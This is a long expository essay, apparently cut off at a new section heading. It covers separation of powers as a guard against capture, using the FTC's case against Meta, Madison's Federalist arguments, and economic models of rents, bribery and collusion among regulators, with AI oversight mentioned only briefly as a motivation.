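# Separation of powers as a protection against capture, and its application to the oversight of AI

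## What separation of powers, conflicting principals and capture mean

Separation of powers means giving different parts of a public decision to different bodies. In the familiar version, a legislature makes the law, an executive carries it out and courts settle disputes about it. Constitution-writers have mostly defended the arrangement as a guard against tyranny. Economists and political scientists also ask a narrower question, which is whether dividing authority makes it harder for one interest, such as a company or a wealthy minority, to control a decision that ought to serve other people. They call this control capture. The same question arises for AI, because governments, outside auditors and other AI models may share oversight of an AI system or the company that built it.

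### The Federal Trade Commission and Meta

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer-protection law, and it answers to Congress, the president and the courts. Congress created it in 1914. The president appoints its five commissioners to seven-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the founding act let a president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The courts become involved when the commission seeks drastic action against a company. When it sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, in 2020 to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp, it needed a federal judge to agree.

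Meta first appealed to the president. *Trump officials sought to stiffen president's spine against Meta* (Smith, 2025) describes a "relentless wave of lobbying" for a settlement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had met Donald Trump three times that year by early April. He had also paid $1 million to Trump's inaugural committee and $25 million to his presidential foundation, the larger sum to settle a lawsuit over Trump's suspended account. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected Meta's settlement offer as not credible, according to Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Defends Strategy Behind Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*. Six days before the trial, Ferguson went to the Oval Office with the Justice Department's head of antitrust and an outside ally of the president. They wanted to talk Trump out of a deal, according to one unnamed person cited by Smith. Trump had not stepped in by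 the time the trial opened on 14 April 2025.

Meta spent $6.5 million on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025 and had roughly one lobbyist for every six members of Congress, as Axios reported in *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The bills Axios mentions concern children's online safety, AI regulation and chip exports, so Meta was lobbying mostly on rules it might face next. Spending was still near that level in April to June 2026, when Issue One counted nearly $6 million and 86 lobbyists in *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026).

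Nobody lobbies a judge in that way, but a company can argue its case and its allies can file briefs. Judge James Boasberg ruled on 18 November 2025 that Meta does not hold a monopoly, and the FTC said in January 2026 that it would appeal (Associated Press, *FTC says it will appeal Meta antitrust decision* (2026)). The US Chamber of Commerce then urged the appeals court to uphold the ruling (Law360, *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*). The FTC was still pursuing its appeal in early October 2026.

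It is hard to say whether Meta captured anything, since a company can win in court because it has the better argument. The April episode also doesn't prove that divided authority provided the protection, because the people who argued with Trump were his own appointees and an ally who accused Zuckerberg of having rigged the 2020 election. The commission's independence was already uncertain. Trump had fired both Democratic commissioners that March, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the firing by six votes to three. The remaining commissioners are all Republicans, as Texas Public Radio reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), and a future president could remove the other party's commissioners in the same way.

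### Principals, agents, veto players and rents

An *agent* acts on behalf of a *principal*, a person or body that tries to direct or reward what the agent does. Voters are principals, and the politicians they elect are their agents. Congress and the president are both principals of the FTC, and they may want different things from it. Economists call it *common agency* when several principals, each acting alone, try to influence the same agent.

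Judge Boasberg fits neither role well. He did not direct the FTC or reward it; he could only refuse what it asked for. That makes him a *veto player*, a person or body whose consent is needed to change the existing policy. Veto players protect the existing policy, so they favor interests that want to keep it. Suppose a change needs the consent of three bodies, and a firm has an even chance of winning over each one independently. The firm has a one in eight chance of getting a change it wants, because it must win over all three, but a seven in eight chance of blocking a change it opposes, because it needs only one. Meta wanted to keep what it owned, so either a settlement from the commission or a refusal from the judge would have been enough.

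*Rents* are resources that office-holders divert to themselves or to their private aims, such as a project that only the president wants. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) models a government whose tax revenue must cover payments to the poor, payments to the rich, and rents for the president and the legislator, so higher rents leave less money for citizens.

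*Capture* is control of a public decision by one interest, at the expense of those the decision was meant to serve. People disagree about whom an agency ought to serve, so they also disagree about what counts as capture. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* quotes Seth Cohen, a lawyer newly arrived in the Trump administration, on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors: "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". This can be seen as an elected president directing his own government, or as one interest taking over a safety regulator. Cohen also handed out hats from a reactor start-up at the regulator's offices, which weakens the first interpretation.

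### How an interest gets control

Models of bribery usually have three layers: a government, a regulator and a firm that alone knows its true costs. The regulator may learn something about those costs. If it tells the government, the government will pay the firm less, so the firm has a reason to buy the regulator's silence. This hidden deal is called a *side contract*. Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, note that cash bribes are rare in practice. A service contract for a relative's company or a tip about listed shares can serve the same purpose.

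Lobbying is open, mostly legal, and needs no bargain. It can also bypass the regulator and appeal to a higher authority, as Meta's did. Lobbying sometimes improves decisions, which makes capture hard to measure. Agrell and Gautier cite a 1992 model by Austen-Smith and Wright in which rival groups give slanted information to a politician who can pay to audit it, and the public gains on average. A large lobbying budget is therefore evidence of effort, but other evidence is needed to show whether the effort worked and at whose expense.

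A promised job can serve as a delayed payment to an official. Even without a promise, an official who hopes to work for the industry later may go easy on it now. This "revolving door" is probably the best-known account of capture, but Agrell and Gautier found the support for it weak, because only a small share of low- and middle-ranking staff looked for or obtained work in the sector they regulated. However, they rely on studies from 1983 and 1992, which are weak evidence about agencies today.

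A regulator's dependence on the firm's own information, which Agrell and Gautier call *soft capture*, is harder to see and requires no misconduct. In their model, the government pays a regulator to report whether a firm's costs are high or low. The government can see that a report has arrived but cannot judge its quality. A proper study costs the regulator money, but the firm offers a less accurate one for free, so the regulator passes that on and keeps the fee.

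Suppose the regulator's own study would correctly identify a low-cost firm nine times in ten, and the firm's study only six times in ten. If the regulator relies on the firm's study, a low-cost firm passes as a high-cost one in 40% of cases instead of 10%, and the government overpays it more often. Economists call this overpayment an "information rent", which differs from the rents of office-holders. The firm and the regulator both gain by doing what is convenient, so there is no side contract for an investigator to find.

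Agrell and Gautier's examples are at least suggestive. In 1974 the US workplace-safety agency relied on industry consultants who put the cost of complying with its vinyl chloride rule at $1 billion; firms spent about a quarter of that. The Swedish electricity regulator endorsed service standards that the industry association had written. When parliament later pressed the regulator for rules of its own, it borrowed the structure and the amounts from the industry's version. Regulators tend to rely on industry like this when they lack staff and time. Nilsen (2026) reported in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* that in March 2026 the NRC was proposing to cut its annual inspection hours by 40% and leave more of the checking to plant operators. The inspectors who work permanently at each plant would stay. Soft capture also makes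 it harder to fix a weak regulator by adding a second one, since both may rely on the same company study.

### Madison's argument

James Madison gave the classic account of why dividing power might protect people. He published it in February 1788, under the shared pen name Publius, to win support for the proposed US constitution. He had already argued in *Federalist 47* (1788) that separation allows departments a "partial agency" in each other's acts, and that the danger comes when the same hands hold the whole power of two departments. In *Federalist 48* (1788) he had also dismissed written boundaries between departments as "parchment barriers", and said that most of the American states had relied on them too much.

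Something else has to keep each department within its limits, and in *The Federalist 51* Publius looks for it in the motives of office-holders. He calls dependence on the people, which in practice means elections, the "primary" control on government. But he argues that experience has shown elections are not enough, so he also wants "auxiliary precautions". These give each office-holder the legal means to resist the others and a personal reason to do so: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." For example, a senator who wants influence will defend the powers of the Senate.

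Most of the practical advice in the essay follows from this. Madison argues that departments should have as little say as possible in choosing each other's members or setting their pay. He makes an exception for appointing judges, because the post demands special skill and because judges with permanent posts soon stop depending on whoever appointed them. The legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, so he would divide it into two chambers, chosen in different ways. He is less sure about giving the executive an absolute veto, because a president might be afraid to use it or might abuse it. State governments add further protection, giving what Madison calls a "double security".

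Publius also warns that one part of society may oppress another through the government, a danger that bears more directly on capture. His main remedy for this is a large country with so many interests that an unjust majority cannot easily form, rather than the division of offices. So rival offices may do little if the same interest controls all of them.

Both sides in the Supreme Court's FTC case can find some support in Madison's argument. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials answer to the public only through a president who can dismiss them, which emphasizes Madison's primary control. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that the ruling raises the president above branches that were once his equals, and so removes an auxiliary control. Both sides can also use Madison's remark about judges, because security of tenure weakens an official's dependence on the president,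 which Congress wanted for the FTC and Roberts objected to.

### Three designs that share a name

People use "separation of powers" loosely for arrangements that protect in different ways and fail in different ways.

One way to separate powers is to split a task into parts. For example, a child cuts a cake and her brother chooses the first slice. Neither approves or repeats the other's work. She cuts evenly because he would take the bigger piece, so the protection depends entirely on the two wanting different things. It fails if they agree beforehand to cheat a third child. A government splits a task when one body sets taxes and another decides how to spend them.

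Joint consent is a stronger requirement. If a club requires two signatures on every cheque, a thief has to win over both signatories. But either signatory can also block an honest payment, out of caution or spite, or demand a favour before signing. Two legislative chambers that must pass the same bill work the same way. Rules that require one body to get another's consent, or let one body block another, are called *checks and balances*, and a constitution can separate powers without having them.

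Duplication means that two overseers do the same check. An *overseer* here is any person, body or AI model that checks an agent's work and can report, block or correct it. For example, both members of a couple might check that the back door is locked before a holiday. Neither needs the other's permission, and only one of them has to notice a problem for it to be caught. But each may grow careless because the other is also checking, and if the lock is broken but feels secure, both will miss the fault. Missing it for the same reason is a *correlated failure*, in which several overseers fail at once from a shared cause.

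Real institutions mix these designs. In the Meta case, the FTC brought the suit and a judge decided it, so they split the task. A forced sale required both to agree, which is joint consent. The Justice Department also enforces competition law, which is close to duplication.

### What needs testing, and with what evidence

The main questions are whether dividing power makes it harder for one interest to take control, and what drawbacks division has. There are respectable formal arguments on each side. Persson, Roland and Tabellini showed that voters can gain when politicians with conflicting interests must share decisions. Acemoglu and colleagues replied that a politician who can take few rents is cheaper for a rich elite to bribe. Division can also cause deadlock and weaken incentives.

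Theory can show that an effect follows from stated assumptions and which assumption it depends on, but not how large the effect is in any actual government. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that presidents and legislatures deal with each other in more complicated ways than their models allow. In an experiment, researchers can change one rule, assign people to it at random and watch what they do, though usually for small stakes and over an afternoon. Statistical comparisons cover real governments over decades, but countries are not assigned constitutions at random. Where voters choose their own checks, whatever led them to that choice may also explain how much corruption a researcher later finds. In Venezuela, for example, 72% of those who voted in a 1999 plebiscite approved a constitution that moved powers from the legislature to the president. Case histories can recover motives and the order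 of events, which the other methods mostly miss, but they lack a comparison, because nobody can observe what would have happened in April 2025 if the two Democratic commissioners had still been in their seats.

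## Models of accountability: how voters gain when two bodies must agree

Economists who study elections often start with a politician who would like to keep public money for herself and voters who can dismiss her. In the simplest models, as Acemoglu (2017) explains in his lectures *Economic Policy under Representative Democracy*, a single elected politician chooses policy and wants to stay in office. Even if voters can see everything she does and set in advance what she must deliver to be re-elected, she still keeps some rents.

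### Why some rents survive an election

Suppose a country has 3 units of income, and its office-holder could tax all of it and keep the proceeds. Another term is worth 1.2 units to her. If voters will re-elect her only if she takes rents of no more than 1 unit, she can take 1 and stay, for a total of 2.2, or take all 3 and leave, so she takes all 3. The lowest rents that voters can hold her to are 1.8, because 1.8 plus the 1.2 from another term equals the 3 she could get by taking everything. In general, the lowest rents voters can enforce equal the most she could take minus the value of another term.

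These figures are unrealistically large because the model assumes that only the next election restrains the office-holder. Real rents may be tiny. Even so, campaign promises don't solve the problem, since no outside authority can enforce them, and more information wouldn't help, since voters in the model already know everything. Voters could instead make the job more valuable or reduce the amount that any one politician can seize. Dividing power can reduce that amount, if voters can get the design right.

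### Separation without checks

Persson, Roland and Tabellini argue in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997) that separating the executive from the legislature prevents abuse only if suitable checks and balances go with it. In the working-paper version, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), they warn that a badly designed separation can harm voters by creating a *common-pool problem*, in which the bodies overuse a shared budget because each bears only part of the cost.

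This could happen if the office in the example were split into two, each worth 0.6 to its holder, and both holders could draw freely on the same 3 units. If voters try to keep total rents at 1.8, they allow each holder 0.9. Either holder could then gain by seizing the 2.1 units that the other leaves, because doing so means giving up only 0.9 in permitted rents and a job worth 0.6, or 1.5 in total. Voters have to tolerate total rents of 2.4 to remove this temptation. Each holder then gets 1.2 in rents and keeps a job worth 0.6, which together equal the 1.8 units available to seize.

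Separation raises rents from 1.8 to 2.4, even though the two jobs together are worth the same as the single job. Each office-holder can take whatever the other leaves, but stands to lose only half as much as a single office-holder would.

### Conflict of interest and required agreement

The remedy Persson and colleagues propose requires that the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests and that policy need the agreement of both. Forteza and Pereyra (2017), in *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances*, simplify this to two moves. First the executive sets total rents, anywhere between zero and some maximum. Then the legislature divides that total between the two of them.

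The legislature moves last and gives itself all the rents, since nothing obliges it to share. The executive expects this, so it would gain nothing from a larger total. Forteza and Pereyra also assume that it dislikes the legislature's rents, so it sets the total at zero. An executive that could make both choices would take the maximum for itself. Dividing the choices therefore gives voters honest government, even though both bodies would like to steal.

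This result depends on the assumption that the executive dislikes the legislature's rents. If the executive were indifferent to them, it would have no reason to prefer a total of zero to any other. The two bodies could also secretly agree to set the total at its maximum and split it equally, and both would gain if each valued its own rents more than it disliked the other's. The order of moves does not protect voters against such a deal. Persson and colleagues saw this danger in parliamentary systems, where the legislature usually chooses the government. In a 1996 version of their paper, *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, they say that the rules for appointing governments must be designed to prevent collusion.

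They also argue that separation can bring out information that officials have and voters lack. Suppose an executive asks for 5 million to build a bridge when both bodies know that 3 million is enough. If legislators would get none of the extra 2 million, and can win votes by keeping taxes down, they have a reason to refuse the request and tell voters why. Voters don't need to know anything about bridges for this to work, but the legislature does. If it took its cost estimates from the executive, it would be like a regulator that passes on a firm's own study, and having interests that conflict with the executive's wouldn't help it find the extra 2 million.

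### Splitting taxes from spending

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (2000), in *Comparative Politics and Public Finance*, use the same idea to compare American-style presidential government with parliamentary government. A simple version of their model has three equal districts, each with an income of 1 and its own legislator. A tax rate *t*, between 0 and 1, raises 3*t* in revenue. Legislators can spend this on a public good that everyone uses (such as roads), on payments to particular districts, or on rents.

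In the presidential version, events happen in this order:

1. Voters in each district decide how well off they must be to re-elect their legislator.
2. One legislator proposes the tax rate, which passes if two of the three vote for it.
3. A different legislator proposes how to spend the revenue, which again needs two votes.
4. Voters see the results and re-elect or dismiss their own legislator.

If either proposal fails, a fixed fallback applies. The main danger to voters comes at step 3, when the spending proposer and one ally could take the whole budget as rents and accept dismissal. Voters can only prevent this by leaving the pair enough rents to make staying equally attractive. The lowest rents they can achieve satisfy this condition:

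γ*r* + 2*R* = 3γ*t*

Here *r* is total rents, and γ (gamma) is the share of each diverted unit that reaches the politicians, since diverting money usually wastes some of it. *R* is the value of re-election to one legislator, so the pair would lose 2*R* if voted out. The left side is what they get by pleasing voters and staying in office, and the right side is what they get by taking everything.

The tax rate *t* limits what the pair can take, and a different legislator proposes it. Voters in the tax proposer's district gain nothing from revenue beyond what pays for the public good and the unavoidable rents, because any more would go to the spending proposer's district or to politicians. The tax proposer has little claim on the extra money either, since the spending proposer gives an ally no more than it takes to win his vote. The tax proposer would rather please his voters and be re-elected,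 so *t* ends up below 1.

In the parliamentary version, the tax and spending proposers are ministers in the same coalition. Either can veto the final package, but a veto brings down the government, which is costly for both. They therefore have to share the proceeds, and both gain from higher taxes. They set *t* at 1, and the condition becomes:

γ*r* + 2*R* = 3γ

Suppose diversion wastes nothing (γ = 1), re-election is worth *R* = 0.6 to each legislator, and separate proposers would settle on a tax rate of 0.7. They collect 2.1. If the pair stole it, they would forfeit re-election, worth 1.2 in total, so rents are 0.9. A cohesive coalition collects 3 and would forfeit the same 1.2, so rents are 1.8. The table compares these results with the earlier examples. In each row, the jobs are worth 1.2 in total.

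| Arrangement | Most they could seize | Value of the jobs they would lose | Total rents | Left for citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One office-holder | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Two bodies drawing freely on one budget | 1.8 for either one | 0.6 for either one | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Cohesive coalition | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Separate tax and spending proposers | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

The cohesive coalition does no better for citizens than a single office-holder, because its two ministers act as one. Separate proposers halve the rents, entirely because the government collects less tax. Rearranging the first condition gives *r* = 3*t* − 2*R*/γ, so rents in the two systems differ by 3(1 − *t*), and neither *R* nor γ affects this gap as long as both systems have some rents. The government spends 1.2 on citizens in both systems, but under separate proposers citizens also keep 0.9 in untaxed income.

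The tax rate of 0.7 is an illustration, and the size of the gain depends heavily on it. At a rate of 0.95, the saving would be 0.15 instead of 0.9. The threat of dismissal also works better when stealing is wasteful. If half of each diverted unit were lost (γ = 0.5), separate proposers would take no rents, and the cohesive coalition would take 0.6.

### What voters lose from division

A less attractive result of the same model is that all the targeted money goes to the spending proposer's own district. The proposer needs only one other vote, so he can choose whichever legislator is cheaper to satisfy. Voters in the other two districts know this, and each district lowers its demands to make its legislator the cheaper ally, until neither receives any payment.

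This also reduces the supply of the public good. Let *H*(*g*) be the benefit that each district gets from an amount *g* of it, and *H*′(*g*) the benefit from one more unit. The spending proposer can use a unit of revenue to give his district either a payment worth 1 or more of the public good, worth *H*′(*g*). He stops adding to the public good when *H*′(*g*) = 1. But all three districts benefit from each unit, so the best level for the country is where 3*H*′(*g*) = 1, or *H*′(*g*) = 1/3. He provides too little because he ignores the two-thirds of the benefit that goes to the other districts. Two coalition partners who both care about their districts may continue until *H*′(*g*) = 1/2, though the parliamentary model has many equilibria and some provide less of the good.

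To compare this loss with the saving in rents, suppose *H*(*g*) = 0.5 ln *g*, so that each extra unit of the public good adds less than the last. The best level is then 1.5, while separate proposers supply 0.5 and a cohesive coalition can supply 1. Supplying 0.5 instead of 1 leaves citizens across the three districts about 0.54 worse off in total, after counting the payments that the money funds instead. The saving in rents was 0.9, so citizens as a whole still gain from division. But if the separate proposers had set the tax rate above about 0.82, the saving would have been too small to offset the loss. The model therefore doesn't support a general claim that division is better for voters, even when politicians are this selfish.

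The gains are also very uneven. Persson and colleagues conclude that the presidential system redistributes toward powerful minorities, and the parliamentary one toward a majority. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1998) reached a similar result by comparing both systems with a simple legislature. Separation of powers reduced waste and the size of government, while cohesion spread the benefits more equally but raised taxes and waste. Division has reduced what politicians take for themselves, but a system in which one district receives all the targeted money isn't free of capture.

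Requiring agreement can also block a policy that voters want. In the model by Forteza and Pereyra, the legislature always opposes reform, and voters choose in a referendum whether to keep the checks or give the executive special powers. Keeping the checks results in no reform and no rents, while special powers result in reform and maximum rents. Let *q* be the probability voters assign to the country needing the reform, and let *k* be the harm they suffer from maximum rents, where the wrong policy causes a harm of 1. Their expected harm is *q* if they keep the checks and (1 − *q*) + *k* if they remove them, so they remove them when 2*q* − 1 is greater than *k*.

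Suppose *k* is 0.4. If the executive calls for reform only when the country needs it, the call raises *q* to 1, and voters give up the checks. If the executive would call for reform in any case, voters learn nothing from the call, and they give up the checks only if *q* was already above 0.7. So voters may knowingly accept some corruption. Forteza and Pereyra think this explains why Latin American presidents with opposite economic programs won popular support for weakening checks.

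### Choosing good politicians as well as restraining bad ones

In the rent models, all politicians are equally capable, and voters use elections only to restrain them. Real voters also want to find out who is good at the job. In *Unified versus Divided Political Authority*, Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita consider a government with two tasks, such as roads and schools, and ask whether voters should elect one manager for both or a separate manager for each. The result on each task is the sum of the manager's effort, her competence at that task, and luck. Voters see only the result, so a manager works hard before an election to look competent.

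A single manager in charge of both tasks gives voters more information about competence. Suppose competence varies among politicians as much as luck does, and someone good at one task is equally good at the other. If a manager with one task beats expectations by 1 unit, voters should attribute half of that to competence. If a manager with both tasks beats expectations by 1 unit on each, they should attribute two-thirds of it to competence, because luck is less likely to explain two good results.

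Voters have more flexibility when separate managers run the roads and the schools. If the roads turn out well and the schools badly, voters can keep the roads manager and dismiss the schools manager, whereas with a single manager they would have to keep or dismiss the same person for both.

One manager also works harder in total than two would. If the two tasks matter equally and require unrelated skills, the model implies about 40% more effort for the same total reward. Her re-election depends on the average of two results, in which good and bad luck partly cancel out, so her effort has more influence on whether she wins. However, when the skills are closely related, success at a minor task helps persuade voters that she is good at the major one, so she spends more time on the minor task than they would like.

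Which arrangement is better depends partly on the pool of politicians. If candidates are very similar, voters gain little from choosing between them, so the better arrangement is the one that gives better incentives. If candidates differ enormously, the ability to dismiss one bad manager matters most, and voters should prefer separate offices.

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita point out that they model only the separation of tasks, without checks and balances, so the roads manager can't block anything the schools manager does. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Persson and colleagues, but they identify a possible drawback of division that the rent conditions leave out, which is lost effort and information. Alexander Hamilton raised a related worry in *Federalist 70*, arguing that "the executive power is more easily confined when it is one". Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita also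 cite studies by Berry and Gersen of American local government, in which dividing authority among elected officials created a common pool and led to larger government. Those officials mostly had separate tasks and no veto over each other, an arrangement in which Persson and colleagues would expect trouble.

### Checks that a president can bypass

Stephenson and Nzelibe (2008), in *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes*, find that voters can do better with a check that the president is free to bypass than with a compulsory one. Their main example is a decision to invade a foreign country. A successful invasion is worth 1 to the voter, a failed one 0, and staying out 1/2, so the voter wants an invasion only if the chance of success is above one half. The president and Congress know this chance, but the voter doesn't. The president and Congress may each be a "Hawk",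 who values invading more than the voter does, or a "Dove", who values it less.

Without elections, and if every chance of success from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a voter who could make the decision herself would get 0.625 on average. A Hawk with a bias of 0.3 invades whenever the chance of success is above 0.2, which lowers the voter's average to 0.58. If an unbiased Congress must approve, it stops the bad invasions and the voter's average returns to 0.625. But if Congress is a Dove with a bias of the same size, it approves only when the chance is above 0.8, and the average is 0.58 again. The voter is no better off than with the Hawk alone, because the country now misses good opportunities instead of starting bad wars. Opposing biases therefore don't automatically cancel out, because the more reluctant body decides.

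Elections give the voter another way to correct the bias. If she suspects that the president is a Hawk, she can punish failure more heavily than she rewards success. This is crude because it also discourages an unbiased president from worthwhile action. Stephenson and Nzelibe compare three sets of rules. With *unilateral authority*, the president decides alone, and the voter can adjust only the president's rewards and punishments. With *mandatory checks*, Congress must approve, so the voter can also reward and punish Congress. With *opt-in checks*, the president may ask Congress or act alone, and the voter can set different rewards and punishments for acting alone.

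Voters do better with mandatory checks than with unilateral authority, and better still with opt-in checks, because a president who has a strong case but faces an obstructive Congress can then go ahead by taking the political risk alone. Under mandatory checks, voters do better when one party controls both branches if bias is unlikely, and when different parties control them if bias is likely. Under opt-in checks, voters always do better when one party controls both branches.

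Surprisingly, adding a veto player in this model doesn't change the overall probability that government adopts a new policy. Congress blocks some proposals, but voters know this and punish the president less severely for failure, so the president proposes more, and the two effects cancel out exactly. Voters reduce the punishment because they no longer need it to be so severe. They still know who is responsible, though to an observer it might look as if the president had used Congress to escape blame.

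Real voters may not notice whether Congress approved a policy. If they don't, they can't adjust the blame, and an extra veto player would reduce the amount of change, as veto players ordinarily do. This inattention would weaken opt-in checks more, because their advantage depends on voters treating a president who acted alone differently from one who had approval. Stephenson and Nzelibe also assume that Congress knows as much as the president does, but admit this is doubtful for military decisions. Their argument for letting presidents bypass a check is therefore weakest where action is secret or its results take years to appear.

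### Presidents who control every proposal

Persson and colleagues modeled presidential government on the United States, where powerful congressional committees divide control of taxes and spending. Robinson and Torvik (2016), in *Endogenous Presidentialism*, argue that presidential systems elsewhere often work differently. In Argentina, Chile and Taiwan, they note, only the president could introduce a budget, and the legislature could not increase spending. Presidents in several countries could also make law by decree.

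In Robinson and Torvik's model, voters elect the president and the legislature separately, so the system has separation of powers. But the president proposes the entire policy and makes legislators a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Parliamentary government has the stronger check in this respect, because a prime minister has to bargain with the members of her coalition, who can remove her. Robinson and Torvik mention that 163 of the 291 prime ministers who served in OECD countries between 1946 and 1995 left office without an election.

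This changes how the rent conditions apply. Separate proposers reduced rents because one politician limited the revenue before another could spend it. A president who proposes both the tax rate and the spending faces no such limit, and is closer to the single office-holder at the start of the argument. The legislature must still consent, but the president can buy the votes of the members who want the least in return. The name "presidential" is therefore not evidence of low rents.

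The main examples are African constitutions. Robinson and Torvik list 21 countries in sub-Saharan Africa that had parliamentary constitutions at independence, and 18 of them later switched to presidential ones. None of the six that started with a presidential constitution switched to a parliamentary one. These changes often removed checks. In Kenya, a 1968 amendment "eliminated [President Jomo] Kenyatta's dependence on a parliamentary majority", according to a study by Widner that Robinson and Torvik quote.

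Robinson and Torvik argue that legislators agree to this, even though a president has more power over them than a prime minister does, because politicians from the majority group fear losing control to the minority. In their model, a minority politician has some chance of forming the government under a parliamentary system, but the majority's leader always wins the presidency. Majority politicians may accept a stronger leader of their own to avoid that risk, especially if the two groups want very different things and the government has little money to share. The list of countries can't prove this explanation, because poverty, ethnic division and ambitious leaders were often present together.

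Robinson and Torvik describe their work as a complement to that of Persson and colleagues, and the two models are compatible. The models differ in who may propose what, which matters more than how a country chooses its leader. France, for example, has a directly elected president, but its cabinet controls most economic proposals and depends on the support of the National Assembly, so it counts as a parliamentary system for the rent conditions.

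## Models of bribery and lobbying: when divided authority is harder to buy and when it is cheaper

The election models leave out firms and rich families who offer officials money or favors. Dividing authority can make bribery harder by adding officials whom an outsider must win over, or by leaving each official less sure what a favor is worth. It can also make bribery cheaper if it leaves officials with few rents of their own.

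### Paying a supervisor to report

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, set out the three-layer model of bribery in general form, with a supervisor between the principal and the agent. In his example, a worker makes parts and an engineer samples them for faults, while the owner sees only that the parts have arrived.

If the owner could see every payment between the engineer and the worker, he could pay the engineer a fixed wage, which would leave her no reason to lie, and pay the worker according to her report. But if payments are hidden, the worker will bribe the engineer to report fewer faults, because he loses money when she reports them, and on a fixed wage she loses nothing by agreeing. Paying her for each fault doesn't help either, because the two could make faulty parts on purpose and share the reward. Tirole concludes that in this extreme case the owner would not hire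 an engineer.

A supervisor is more useful when the agent can't manufacture the thing she is looking for, as in the usual model of a regulated firm, where the firm can't choose its costs and the regulator sometimes finds proof that they are low. Let *G* be the extra profit the firm keeps if she hides the proof. The firm would pay up to *G* for her silence. But hidden payments are awkward and risky, so each unit the firm pays is worth only *k* to her, where *k* is at most 1. The government can prevent the deal by paying her a reward *s* for the proof, provided that

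*s* ≥ *kG*

A scheme that meets this condition is *collusion-proof*, meaning it pays the regulator enough to make a side contract unattractive. Suppose silence is worth 10 million to the firm and *k* is 0.8. A reward of 8 million is then enough to stop the regulator from selling her silence, which she would otherwise do every time she found proof. The government still gains 2 million each time, because it stops overpaying the firm by 10 million.

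The government can reduce the reward by making bribes harder to pass on, which lowers *k*, or by lowering *G*, the extra profit a low-cost firm earns by posing as a high-cost one. The firm earns this profit on every unit it sells, so lowering *G* usually means ordering less from firms that claim high costs. Honesty then requires the public to give up some output as well as pay the reward.

Tirole thought the threat of such deals could explain some common organizational practices. People who work together for years find it easier to exchange favors, which is a reason to rotate civil servants and hire outside consultants. Impersonal rules leave a supervisor with fewer decisions to trade for favors. Tirole's direct evidence was more limited, and included the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their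 workers when managers wanted information. The foremen might have done so out of loyalty, without being paid.

A supervisor can also take money not to investigate at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and shows that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

### Why two regulators may demand smaller bribes

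Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, studied whether splitting a regulator's job could lower the cost of keeping regulators honest. None of their regulators is benevolent, and each would collude with the firm if doing so were profitable. Separation can still help, because each regulator knows less about how much the firm would pay.

Suppose an electricity company's fuel costs and network costs can each be low or high. One regulator inspects the fuel costs and another inspects the network costs. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that bribes involve no waste (*k* = 1).

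1. The fuel regulator finds proof that fuel costs are low. She doesn't know whether network costs are low as well.
2. The company does know. Hiding the proof is worth 10 million to it if network costs are low, and 6 million if they are high, because a company with a cheaper network sells more electricity and earns the hidden margin on each unit.
3. The regulator names a price for her silence. If she asks for 10 million, the company refuses whenever its network costs are high. If she asks for 6 million, it always accepts.
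4. The safe offer earns her 6 million, so a reward of 6 million for the proof is enough to keep her honest.

A single regulator who inspected both would also know the network costs, so she could ask for exactly 10 million or exactly 6 million. The government would have to match her price in each case, which would cost 8 million on average if the two cases are equally likely. Separation saves 2 million each time the fuel regulator finds proof, without making her any more honest.

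Laffont and Martimort's result depends on the demanding assumption that regulators make safe offers, which the company accepts whatever its private circumstances. If a refusal had no consequences, the fuel regulator could ask for 10 million and, when the company refused, hand over the proof and collect her 6 million reward. To stop her from trying, the government would have to offer a reward of 10 million in every case, which is more than the 8 million average for a single regulator. But if the company also exposed her when it refused, she would lose the reward. Asking for 10 million would then bring her 10 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 5 million, so she would prefer the safe offer. Separation is therefore more promising where officials who ask for too much run a real risk of exposure.

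The regulators also must not collude with each other. If they pool what they know, they can set the bribe for their silence as precisely as a single regulator could, and the saving disappears. Coordination is also the main danger in Hemsley's *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency* (2016). In that model, separation prevents regulators who know the firm's type from jointly taking its whole information rent. Separation is the better arrangement when the regulated projects are large.

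A government can try to set the overseers against each other. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) add a second supervisor to watch the first, which raises the question of who watches the second. They design rewards and punishments that lead the two to police each other, rather than adding a third. Suppose each supervisor gets 5 if both stay silent about a firm. If only one reports, the government pays that one 8 and fines the other 2, and if both report, each gets 1. Each supervisor then does better by reporting, whatever the other does.

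Still, both supervisors would prefer that neither report, and if they expect to work together for years, they may learn to trust each other. Laffont and Meleu (1997), in *Reciprocal Supervision, Collusion and Organizational Design*, find that when two agents supervise each other, better information about each other may harm the principal. It can then be better to drop one of the two supervisory roles or give the job to an outsider.

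### Lobbying one regulator or two

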